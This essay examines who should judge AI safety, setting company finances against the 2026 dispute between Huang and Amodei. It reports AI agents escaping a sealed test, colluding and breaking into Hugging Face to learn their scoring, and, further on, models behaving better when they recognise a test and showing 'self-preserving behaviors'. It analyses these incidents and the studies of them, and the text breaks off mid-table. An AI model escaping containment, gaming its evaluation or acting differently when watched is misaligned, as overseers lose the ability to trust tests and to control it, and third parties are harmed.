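# Who should judge whether AI is safe, and how commercial interests shape safety claims

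## The companies in the dispute and how they earn their money

The companies that build artificial intelligence also tell the public how dangerous it is. A *safety claim* is a public statement that a system, or AI in general, is or is not dangerous, or that a safeguard works. Most people who can make such a claim with inside knowledge work for a company that sells AI. They have a *conflict of interest* because they gain from one answer to the question they must judge.

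The dispute became a public quarrel in September 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argued that existing law was enough and that predictions of human extinction were not science. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, were asking the industry to slow down. Critics attributed both positions to financial interests. Whether that explanation is right depends partly on what each company sells and to whom.

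### The five layers

Huang described the industry as a five-layer cake in an interview with New York Times podcast host Ezra Klein, recounted in Chinese in *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026). The bottom layer is energy. Above it are chips, then infrastructure (the data centers and cloud services that Huang calls AI factories), then models, and at the top applications, meaning the uses of models in law, medicine, manufacturing and every other trade.

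Money mostly runs down the cake. Suppose a law firm subscribes to a tool that reads contracts. The firm pays the company that made the tool, and that company pays for each use of a model. The seller of the model spends much of what it takes in on computing power, which it largely rents from cloud companies. The cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia or a competitor, and electricity from a utility. (The data center pays the power bill, so the layers are not strictly a ladder.)

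A *developer*, or AI laboratory, is a company that trains models. The most important developers in this dispute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their best products are *frontier models*, meaning models that are among the most capable at the time. A *hardware vendor* sells the chips and systems that developers use to train and run AI. The main vendor in this dispute is Nvidia.

In practice, a company can work in several layers of the industry. Google trains the Gemini models and runs a cloud business, which has received Nvidia's newest systems, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google also sells computing to Anthropic, a competing model developer, and is one of its investors. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the companies that took part in a $26 billion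 private sale of Anthropic shares in November. When a supplier is also a shareholder, some of the money it invests comes back to it as payment for computing.

### What each company earns

The three companies in the dispute publish very different amounts about themselves. Nvidia is publicly traded and issues quarterly results. Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October, before it first sold shares to the public. OpenAI remains private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) is a Bloomberg report that bases the revenue figure on one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives OpenAI's operating loss, which also comes from an unnamed source.

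| Company | Latest quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Who stands behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | to October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | profit of $77.5 billion | the company |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | loss of $567 million | the company |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | about $10 billion | loss of $10.9 billion | unnamed sources |

Nvidia's operating profit was nearly three times what the two developers took in together. Its revenue had been $96.2 billion one quarter earlier and $57 billion a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of the latest total, or about 93%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of that to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Most of the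 developers' money therefore reaches Nvidia indirectly, through the clouds that rent computing to them. Expecting growth, Nvidia had committed by the end of October to buying $390 billion from its suppliers, up from $279 billion three months before, and it must pay whether or not its customers keep buying.

Anthropic charges by use. Its prospectus, the document that a company must file before it offers shares, puts revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) sets out. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion. Most of the money comes from businesses, more than 11,900 of which had each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding year. Five customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue. (The prospectus also shows a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. This sounds ruinous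 and mostly isn't: about $72 billion of it is a paper charge, because the securities that Anthropic had given its investors rose in value along with the company.)

The larger pressure on Anthropic comes from its spending commitments. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up the named computing contracts, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and others, to roughly $637 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the same filing, puts the total nearer $800 billion. Contracts on that scale make sense only if revenue keeps growing steeply. But Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion that Anthropic had before the share sale, so it is in no immediate danger of running out of money.

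OpenAI has a larger consumer business than Anthropic. It told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, some 8.5% of those who use it each week, and since early 2026 it has shown advertisements to others. The Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that business customers nonetheless supply most of its revenue. The same article explains that the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion partly reflects different accounting. When a cloud company resells a developer's models, Anthropic counts the sale in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If both used the same method, the gap would be smaller, but how much smaller is not public.

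Some reports also use a looser figure, "annualized" revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a full year. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, citing unnamed people. Later reports are hard to reconcile with that figure. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who gave $50 billion as the current pace and $70 billion as OpenAI's projection for the end of the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the pace was still about $50 billion two months later, but gives no source. The lower figure is more likely, because a quarter with $10 billion of sales averages out to $40 billion a year. A fast-growing company could plausibly end such a quarter at a pace of $50 billion, but reaching $70 billion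 would require a very unusual jump in sales in September.

A slowdown would affect these companies differently. Anthropic and OpenAI would start selling newer models later than planned, while still paying for computing in the meantime. Nvidia sells to nearly all developers, so it does not need any particular one to win, but it does need somebody to keep building data centers.

### The Hugging Face breach

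Much of the autumn's argument goes back to an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. It ran the models as *agents*, programs that plan and carry out a task without a person directing each step. The test environment was meant to be sealed, but the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. About a week later, on July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident," according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

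OpenAI investigated itself and published its report on August 26, alongside reports from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main purpose was to learn how the test would score them.

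Both containment and alignment had failed. *Containment* means keeping a system under test from acting outside its test environment, and *alignment* means making it pursue what its developers intend, by means they accept. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but the agents targeted the scoring by means that nobody at OpenAI had accepted. Huang also named both failures to Klein and called them engineering problems. Klein replied that the system had never been on sale. A check that applies only when a product is released would therefore have come too late for Hugging Face.

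(Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face.)

### Four decisions inside one question

The question of who should decide whether AI is safe involves four decisions: how much risk is acceptable, whether tests show that a system stays within that level, whether to train or release the system, and who may overrule the company. People in this dispute often agree on one of these decisions but talk as though they disagreed on all of them.

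No test can settle how much risk is acceptable. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern AI, has put the chance that AI destroys society at around 10%, a number Huang calls irresponsible and unscientific. Even if they agreed on 1%, they would still have to decide whether that was tolerable, and for whom, since many of the people harmed would never have bought anything from an AI company.

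Whether tests show that a system meets the standard is a technical matter, at least once the standard is written down. Engineers call this *verification*, which means checking a product against a written specification before release. Developers do most of it themselves and publish the results in a *system card*, a report on a model's tests and risks that comes out with the model. A *third-party auditor*, an outside body that checks a company's safety claims, can examine evidence that the card leaves out. METR did something similar at Anthropic this autumn. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Huang, too, told Klein that he favored outside safety audits.

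Someone then has to act on the result by deciding whether to train the next model and whether to release the finished one. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would not pace alone. In late November, however, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its latest model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

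Courts already have some power to overrule AI companies after damage has occurred, through the liability laws on which Huang relies. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wants the government to have authority in advance to halt a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. Owners and boards can also have this power. Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, while the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can override the trust. Giving this power to a government risks *regulatory capture*, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

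Huang and Amodei disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept outside audits, and both think a developer should hold back a model that is not ready. They disagree about whether a company can realistically do that while its rivals continue, and whether the state should be able to force it to.

### The argument from July to December 2026

- July 21: OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face.
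- July 30: Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown its systems breaking into three organizations, which it did not name.
- August 5: Meta's Muse model broke into another company during a security test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration by the testing firm.
- August 26: OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on the Hugging Face breach.
- Early September: Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
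- September 12: Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the whole industry to slow down.
- September 17: OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models, and Betz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*, reported Huang's advice to a summit in Scotland: "If it's not ready, just hold it back."
- September 18: Huang told CBS News that the industry needed no new rules, and Google, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, reported that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies during a test in May.
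- September 23: Klein released his interview with Huang, in which he confronted him with an open letter from AI workers who said that competition kept companies from slowing down by themselves.
- September 28: OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.
- October 26: Anthropic filed its prospectus, in which it warned investors that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors," as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports.
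- November 3: Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made a federal AI safety law more likely.
- November 12: Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, which Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) connects with his personal conduct and not with the safety dispute; Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over for the time being.
- November 19: Anthropic's shares began trading after a record sale that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei promised that the company would not bend to "business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.
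- November 30: Amodei announced the training delay in a second essay, which also backed tighter controls on exports of chips such as Nvidia's, and hours later Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people.

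## The case that safety is an engineering task for developers

Huang set out his argument most fully in the interview that Klein released on September 23. He began by defining an agent, which in 冷眸's version is software that has an objective, makes a plan and optimizes toward that objective. He saw nothing mysterious in many agents working together, because computers have run cooperating processes for decades. Programmers "spawned" and "killed" those processes, and put them to "sleep," long before anyone called them agents, and nobody concluded that the processes were alive. When Klein described systems that pursue a goal relentlessly, Huang objected to the word, saying that relentlessness takes willpower and a computer has only electrical power.

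If agents are ordinary software, then what happened at Hugging Face was a malfunction of the kind engineers know how to handle. According to Huang, OpenAI had failed to isolate the agents (containment) and had given them an incomplete objective (alignment), so they took the most direct route to a good score. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits.

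He has been more concrete about containment. *Segurança de agentes de IA é problema de engenharia solucionável* (2026), a Portuguese-language report of his interview with the broadcaster CNBC, gives his recipe: take away all of an agent's permissions, then grant only those that the task needs, much as a web browser keeps each site away from the rest of the computer. By December 2 he also wanted continuous monitoring, and teams of attackers and defenders who would work against each other in a simulated environment before release, as EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C* (2026) reports. (He was chief executive again by then. Nvidia's board had reinstated him on November 23, eleven days after he resigned, according to The Standard's *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage* (2026).)

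The company should not release the product until the fixes work. A car company that knows its new model is unsafe can decline to sell it, and Huang thinks an AI company has the same freedom. "These are companies with agency," he told Klein, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. Anyone who ships an unsafe product already faces civil liability and perhaps criminal charges, so the country should apply its existing laws. If a laboratory says that its experiments will always get out and damage the world, Huang said, "we have to shut the labs down." He promised to do the same to Nvidia if it ever lost control.

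In September he said, "We don't need any new laws," according to Business Today. But he also told CNBC that regulation should grow as the technology matures, and that he objected to regulating an industry before understanding it.

### Speed and the market

Huang went further in 2023, when others were calling for a pause in the development of generative AI, and argued that developers should speed up for the sake of safety. "We need to accelerate the development of AI as fast as possible," he said in a discussion that Goldman Sachs published. He argued that safety itself requires technology: modern cars are safer than old ones because the technology advanced, and ChatGPT became safer through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Other techniques tie a model's answers to a known set of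 documents or to the laws of physics. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) reports that he was still urging companies to move "as fast as we can." ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) reports that he called the choice between speed and safety a false one at a Salesforce conference that same week.

His examples support faster work on safety techniques, which hardly anyone opposes. Human feedback, for instance, made models both more useful and less likely to give dangerous answers, and nobody could have developed it on paper. But a developer could do ten times as much of this work without expanding the rest of its research. The car example also fits his argument poorly, because federal standards that Congress authorized in 1966 have required seat belts in American cars since 1968.

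In the same discussion, Huang said that existing agencies would regulate AI in their own industries, with the highway safety agency covering cars, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) things people consume. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and the FDA must approve a new drug before it is sold, which is much stricter than waiting for lawsuits. So Huang has already accepted quite strict regulation for AI in some uses. But none of the three agencies would have had a reason to examine OpenAI's test in July, because the AI agents in it were not part of a car, a plane or a drug.

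Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers have a reason to do the safety engineering without being forced. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote on September 15, and a laboratory that neglects alignment "will fall behind" (Asianet Newsable, *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*). Liability gives developers the same incentive. As evidence, Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. He also said that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve users, which he considers safer than racing to have AI improve AI. He added that other laboratories could make the same commitment (Business Standard, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

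This is a good argument about faults that customers notice. A coding agent that deletes its users' files will lose those users within days. The argument is much weaker for rare faults. If an agent does something terrible once in ten million tasks, almost no customer will see it, and a safer competitor gains nothing for its effort. The argument also covers only customers, and in that test Hugging Face was a third party, not a customer of OpenAI. And an agent that is perfectly aligned with its user, in Zuckerberg's sense of doing what the user asks, will also do what a criminal asks unless the developer has trained it to refuse some of its own customers.

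(Zuckerberg has a separate argument in his essay. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warns against concentrating AI in a few institutions. That might well protect people from a tyrant with an obedient AI. It does less about a disobedient one, particularly if everybody is running a copy of the same model.)

### The chip analogy

Huang cites Nvidia as an example of proper engineering. By his account, about 80% of the company's effort goes into verification and 20% into design, while most AI laboratories put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects the laboratories' ratio to reverse, and he told Klein that the computing they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese account by 董, also reports his view that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, so evaluation counts as technical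 progress. The percentages are his estimates, but chip companies do spend heavily on verification because they cannot repair a circuit once it is in a customer's machine.

In rough outline, chip verification starts with engineers writing down what the chip must do for each instruction. Designers turn that description into circuits. Other engineers then simulate the circuits, compare the results with the description, and for some parts prove mathematically that the circuits match the description on every possible input.

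The Pentium division bug shows how much depends on the written description. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The cause was five entries missing from a table inside the chip. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, so ordinary testing was unlikely to catch the fault. The replacement program cost the company $475 million. Because nobody disputed what the right answer to a division was, engineers could recognize the fault, trace it to the table, and use mathematical proofs to check later designs.

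A general model has no complete specification of this kind. Suppose a user asks for help getting an ex-husband to answer messages. The right response depends on why he stopped answering, and sensible people would disagree about it even if they knew the reason. Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These are written in prose, and their principles can conflict and take judgment to apply, so nobody can test a model against them and get a complete list of where it departs from them.

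Huang's definition of alignment has the same gap. To tell software which ways of reaching a goal are off limits, someone must first think of them. Probably no one at OpenAI would have thought to forbid a model from breaking into Hugging Face to find out how it was being scored. A general rule against breaking into computers would have covered the case, but the tester would then have to check that the model follows the rule under every kind of pressure and in every form the situation might take.

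Containment fits the analogy far better and is the best part of Huang's case. "Nothing leaves this network" is a short specification, and engineers can check a network against it without knowing the agent's goals. If OpenAI had met that specification in July, the agents could still have schemed over the scoring, but they would not have affected Hugging Face. Containment becomes harder when someone buys an agent to send mail, move money and use the web. The agent needs permissions to do any work, and each one makes the specification longer. Nvidia has released open-source software for containing agents, but according to Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog*, it will not by itself stop a model from deceiving people or making mistakes, and the companies that use it must write the rules themselves.

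Chips also differ from models in that people design each circuit and can consult the design when it misbehaves. Developers train a model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what those numbers do. Huang's instruction to find the root cause is sound, but when a model misbehaves, the cause may lie in numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

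### What a clean test result can prove

Without a full specification, developers can still agree on some outcomes that must never happen, run the model many times and count how often those outcomes occur. If a developer sees no failures in 3,000 test runs, and runs fail independently of each other, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is because, if each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

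Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day once a model is on sale and runs a million times a day. A million daily runs is a modest figure, given that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
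| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 a day |
| 11 billion | about 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in ten years |

The middle column gives an upper limit on the true rate. The rate may be much lower, or zero, but the developer cannot learn that from the test. Reaching the bottom row would take 30 years at a million test runs a day.

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found break-ins at three organizations. Assuming one run per organization (there may have been more), that is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a tester who tried 3,000 runs would have had a 94% chance of seeing no break-ins.

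Safety engineers studied this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the standard for the most critical aircraft systems, roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing alone that software meets this standard would take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years on one machine. They also considered using several separately written programs, so that one catches another's mistakes. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses would both fail only once in a million if their failures are independent, but confirming independence at that level would take the same infeasible amount of testing. The same problem applies to an AI system behind two barriers, since a trick that defeats one may defeat the other.

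Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a program has run for a certain time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for the same time again. A year without an accident is therefore decent evidence about the next year but very little evidence about the next thousand years.

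A defender of Huang's view could fairly reply that airliners fly anyway, and that their software has an excellent record. But the industry achieves this by keeping critical programs small, restricting what they may do, tracing each line of code to a written requirement, and reviewing how the program was made. Testing only completes the case for safety. A language model is large, does nearly anything, and has no comparable lines of code to trace.

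When Huang dismissed Hinton's 10% estimate, he reminded Klein that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists, who are still in work. That is a reasonable ground for distrusting the estimate, but it doesn't support a lower one. If tests cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in a million from zero, a confident belief that the risk of catastrophe is negligible has no better basis than Hinton's guess, unless some other argument supports it.

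### When the model recognizes the test

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does afterwards. This is true of a chip, which cannot tell the difference, but language models are increasingly able to recognize when somebody is testing them. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests and which came from real use. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. The models dated from mid-2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

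Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the research group Apollo, found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that AI models behave differently when they recognize a test. They trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from the people in charge. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. Huang could cite that result, as it looks like an engineering fix that cut a fault about thirtyfold. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to strengthen the awareness, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement therefore came from models behaving better because they recognized a likely test, and the experiment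 does not establish how much.

Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's September 2025 system card reports that it mentioned being tested in about 13% of the conversations an automated auditor set up. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, misbehavior rose somewhat.

So the 3/*n* rule can fail in a way that more test runs won't fix. If a model fails once in 1,000 real tasks but never fails when a task looks like a test, a developer could do a billion test runs and learn nothing about how it performs on real tasks. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use helps for a while. Monitoring real use also helps, but it finds failures after they have happened to someone.

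The runs may not be independent of one another either. OpenAI's 1,200 agents were supposed to be separate trials, but they exchanged messages, and some 700 took part in one attack. Counting that as 700 failures gives a very different rate from counting it as one, and the formula doesn't determine which count is right.

### Is existing law enough?

Huang leans on the law to punish companies that get the engineering wrong. Several kinds of American law could apply, and they fit unevenly.

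The hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes those who *intentionally* enter a computer without authorization. OpenAI's employees intended to run a sealed test, so a prosecutor would have to find the intent elsewhere. The obvious candidate is the agent itself, but in Huang's view software has no will. That view is hard to reconcile with expecting the hacking law to punish what agents do. Victims may also sue for damages under the act, but it expressly excludes claims over the negligent design of software.

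That leaves tort law, the general law of compensation for harm. A victim can sue for negligence if the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. But courts in many states refuse to compensate financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged, and data breaches often cause that kind of loss. Product liability is stricter, because the victim doesn't always have to prove carelessness. It applies to products that a company sells or distributes, though, and for a long time it was unclear whether software was a product.

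Courts have begun to answer that. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after the death of her teenage son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the app could count as a product where the claim concerned its design, and let the case go ahead. This supports Huang, because the judge applied an old body of law to a new technology without help from Congress. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what a careful developer would have done, and other developers still have no standard to follow.

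The largest payment came from a copyright case, in which Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. Existing law can therefore make an AI company pay a large sum. It worked in this case because the victims were identifiable, the copying was easy to prove, and the statute sets damages per work, so no one had to measure the harm. An AI accident may have none of these features.

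Legislators have passed new laws to fill a few of the gaps they saw in older ones. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in about every 13 minutes. In the European Union, a revised directive extends strict product liability to software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. Meanwhile, Tom's Hardware reports that laboratories that agreed to slow down face a suit over it under existing antitrust law.

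### A company cannot pay more than it owns

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell described a limit on liability that applies even if courts always reach the right verdict. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it reason to prevent any harm that costs less to prevent than to pay for. Shavell argued that the great advantage of liability is that it leaves the decision to the company, which usually knows its own risks better than a regulator does. This argument supports Huang's position. But liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm if the company might escape suit or if the harm could exceed what it is able to pay.

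Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, roughly the world's yearly economic output. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose only the $1 trillion it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A $5 billion safeguard that removed the risk would prevent expected harm worth twenty times its cost, but it would leave shareholders at least $4 billion worse off on average.

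The numbers are invented, and real executives may care about more than the expected payment. Most people would rather not cause a catastrophe even if someone else pays for it. But that restraint would come from conscience, and Huang's argument relies on liability. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

The limit hardly matters for accidents the size of the Hugging Face breach, because any of the large developers could pay for those many times over. To extend liability to larger accidents, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been enormous, so that a company pays for the uninsurable risk while it still can. He would also require developers to carry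 insurance. This is probably the best repair available for the liability argument, but courts would have to depart from settled practice on punitive damages and legislatures would have to write the insurance rule, so following Huang's advice on the existing laws, "Apply it," would not be enough.

### The breach came before any release

Klein's objection that OpenAI's agents had never been on sale doesn't depend on statistics. It counts against the strictest branch of liability law as much as against Huang's rule about unready products, because that branch covers only products that a company has supplied to others.

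Huang answered by applying his rule to an earlier stage. He said a laboratory that has an accident should find the cause, develop a fix and improve its process, as any engineering company would. As long as the laboratory knows what went wrong, the problem is an engineering one. It must close only if it says it cannot contain its experiments at all.

As a matter of engineering, that is hard to fault. It is also, at the extreme, harsher than what Amodei wants, which is a government able to halt individual models. And companies have shown some of the agency that Huang credits them with. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Znews' *Nvidia đưa máy tính lên không gian* (2026) reports both Anthropic's postponement of a new model and its use of Nvidia's containment software. (Klein also argued that rivalry makes it costly to stop alone, which is a separate matter.)

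But almost no laboratory is likely to describe itself in terms that would trigger Huang's rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all had models break out of tests and into other organizations, and each could honestly say that it understood the fault and was fixing it, then say so again after the next escape. The rule is clear for developers that can contain their models and for those that admit they can't, but it leaves the decision to a developer that thinks it can probably contain a model more capable than any it has tested. A court could order such a company to stop, but only if someone convinced a judge that serious harm was likely and imminent, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

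## The case that companies cannot hold back alone

When a developer judges that it can probably contain its next model, its rivals are training theirs, and the laboratories say this competition distorts the judgment. A company that stops may lose its place in the market, and if the others carry on, stopping may not make anyone safer.

### The letter and the essay

Employees made this case first. On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 people at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," meaning AI research done by AI systems. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists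 of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, counted 1,224 names a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

The signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary, which is a more modest request than a slowdown. Their reason was that each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

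Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). The second was the Hugging Face breach. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

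Under his plan, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be useful.

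His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

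Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that the first step binds only the company making the promise, while the others also bind its competitors. This is hardly an objection to the plan, because if no company can stop alone, any remedy has to bind competitors. But it affects how much readers can infer from the plan about Amodei's sincerity. Il Foglio treats the first step as credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality. A company gives up much less by asking for rules that also slow its rivals.

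On the second step, Amodei wrote that companies should set voluntary standards while legislation is pending, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He preferred regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily," as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

Altman answered the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Reece's *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). He also welcomed federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin. That is a partial concession to Huang, since it means companies can do at least part of this now. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's essay. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that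 companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). This is a much weaker form of restraint, because a company that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one.

Huang replied that the laboratories are "companies with agency." When Klein put the letter to him, he denied that anybody was pushing them to ship untested products. Dina reports that he was surprised that chief executives wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability law to slow down, and that he said the request was new to him. He was right that they wanted an antitrust exemption, since Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. But Amodei took the opposite position on liability in November, writing that AI legislation should leave existing liability intact and that obeying it should not protect a company from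 being sued. thezvi quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei rejected only the view that liability is enough by itself.

### An example with two companies

The laboratories are describing a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term two days after the letter came out.

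Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers below stand for how well each company does, measured mostly by profit.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
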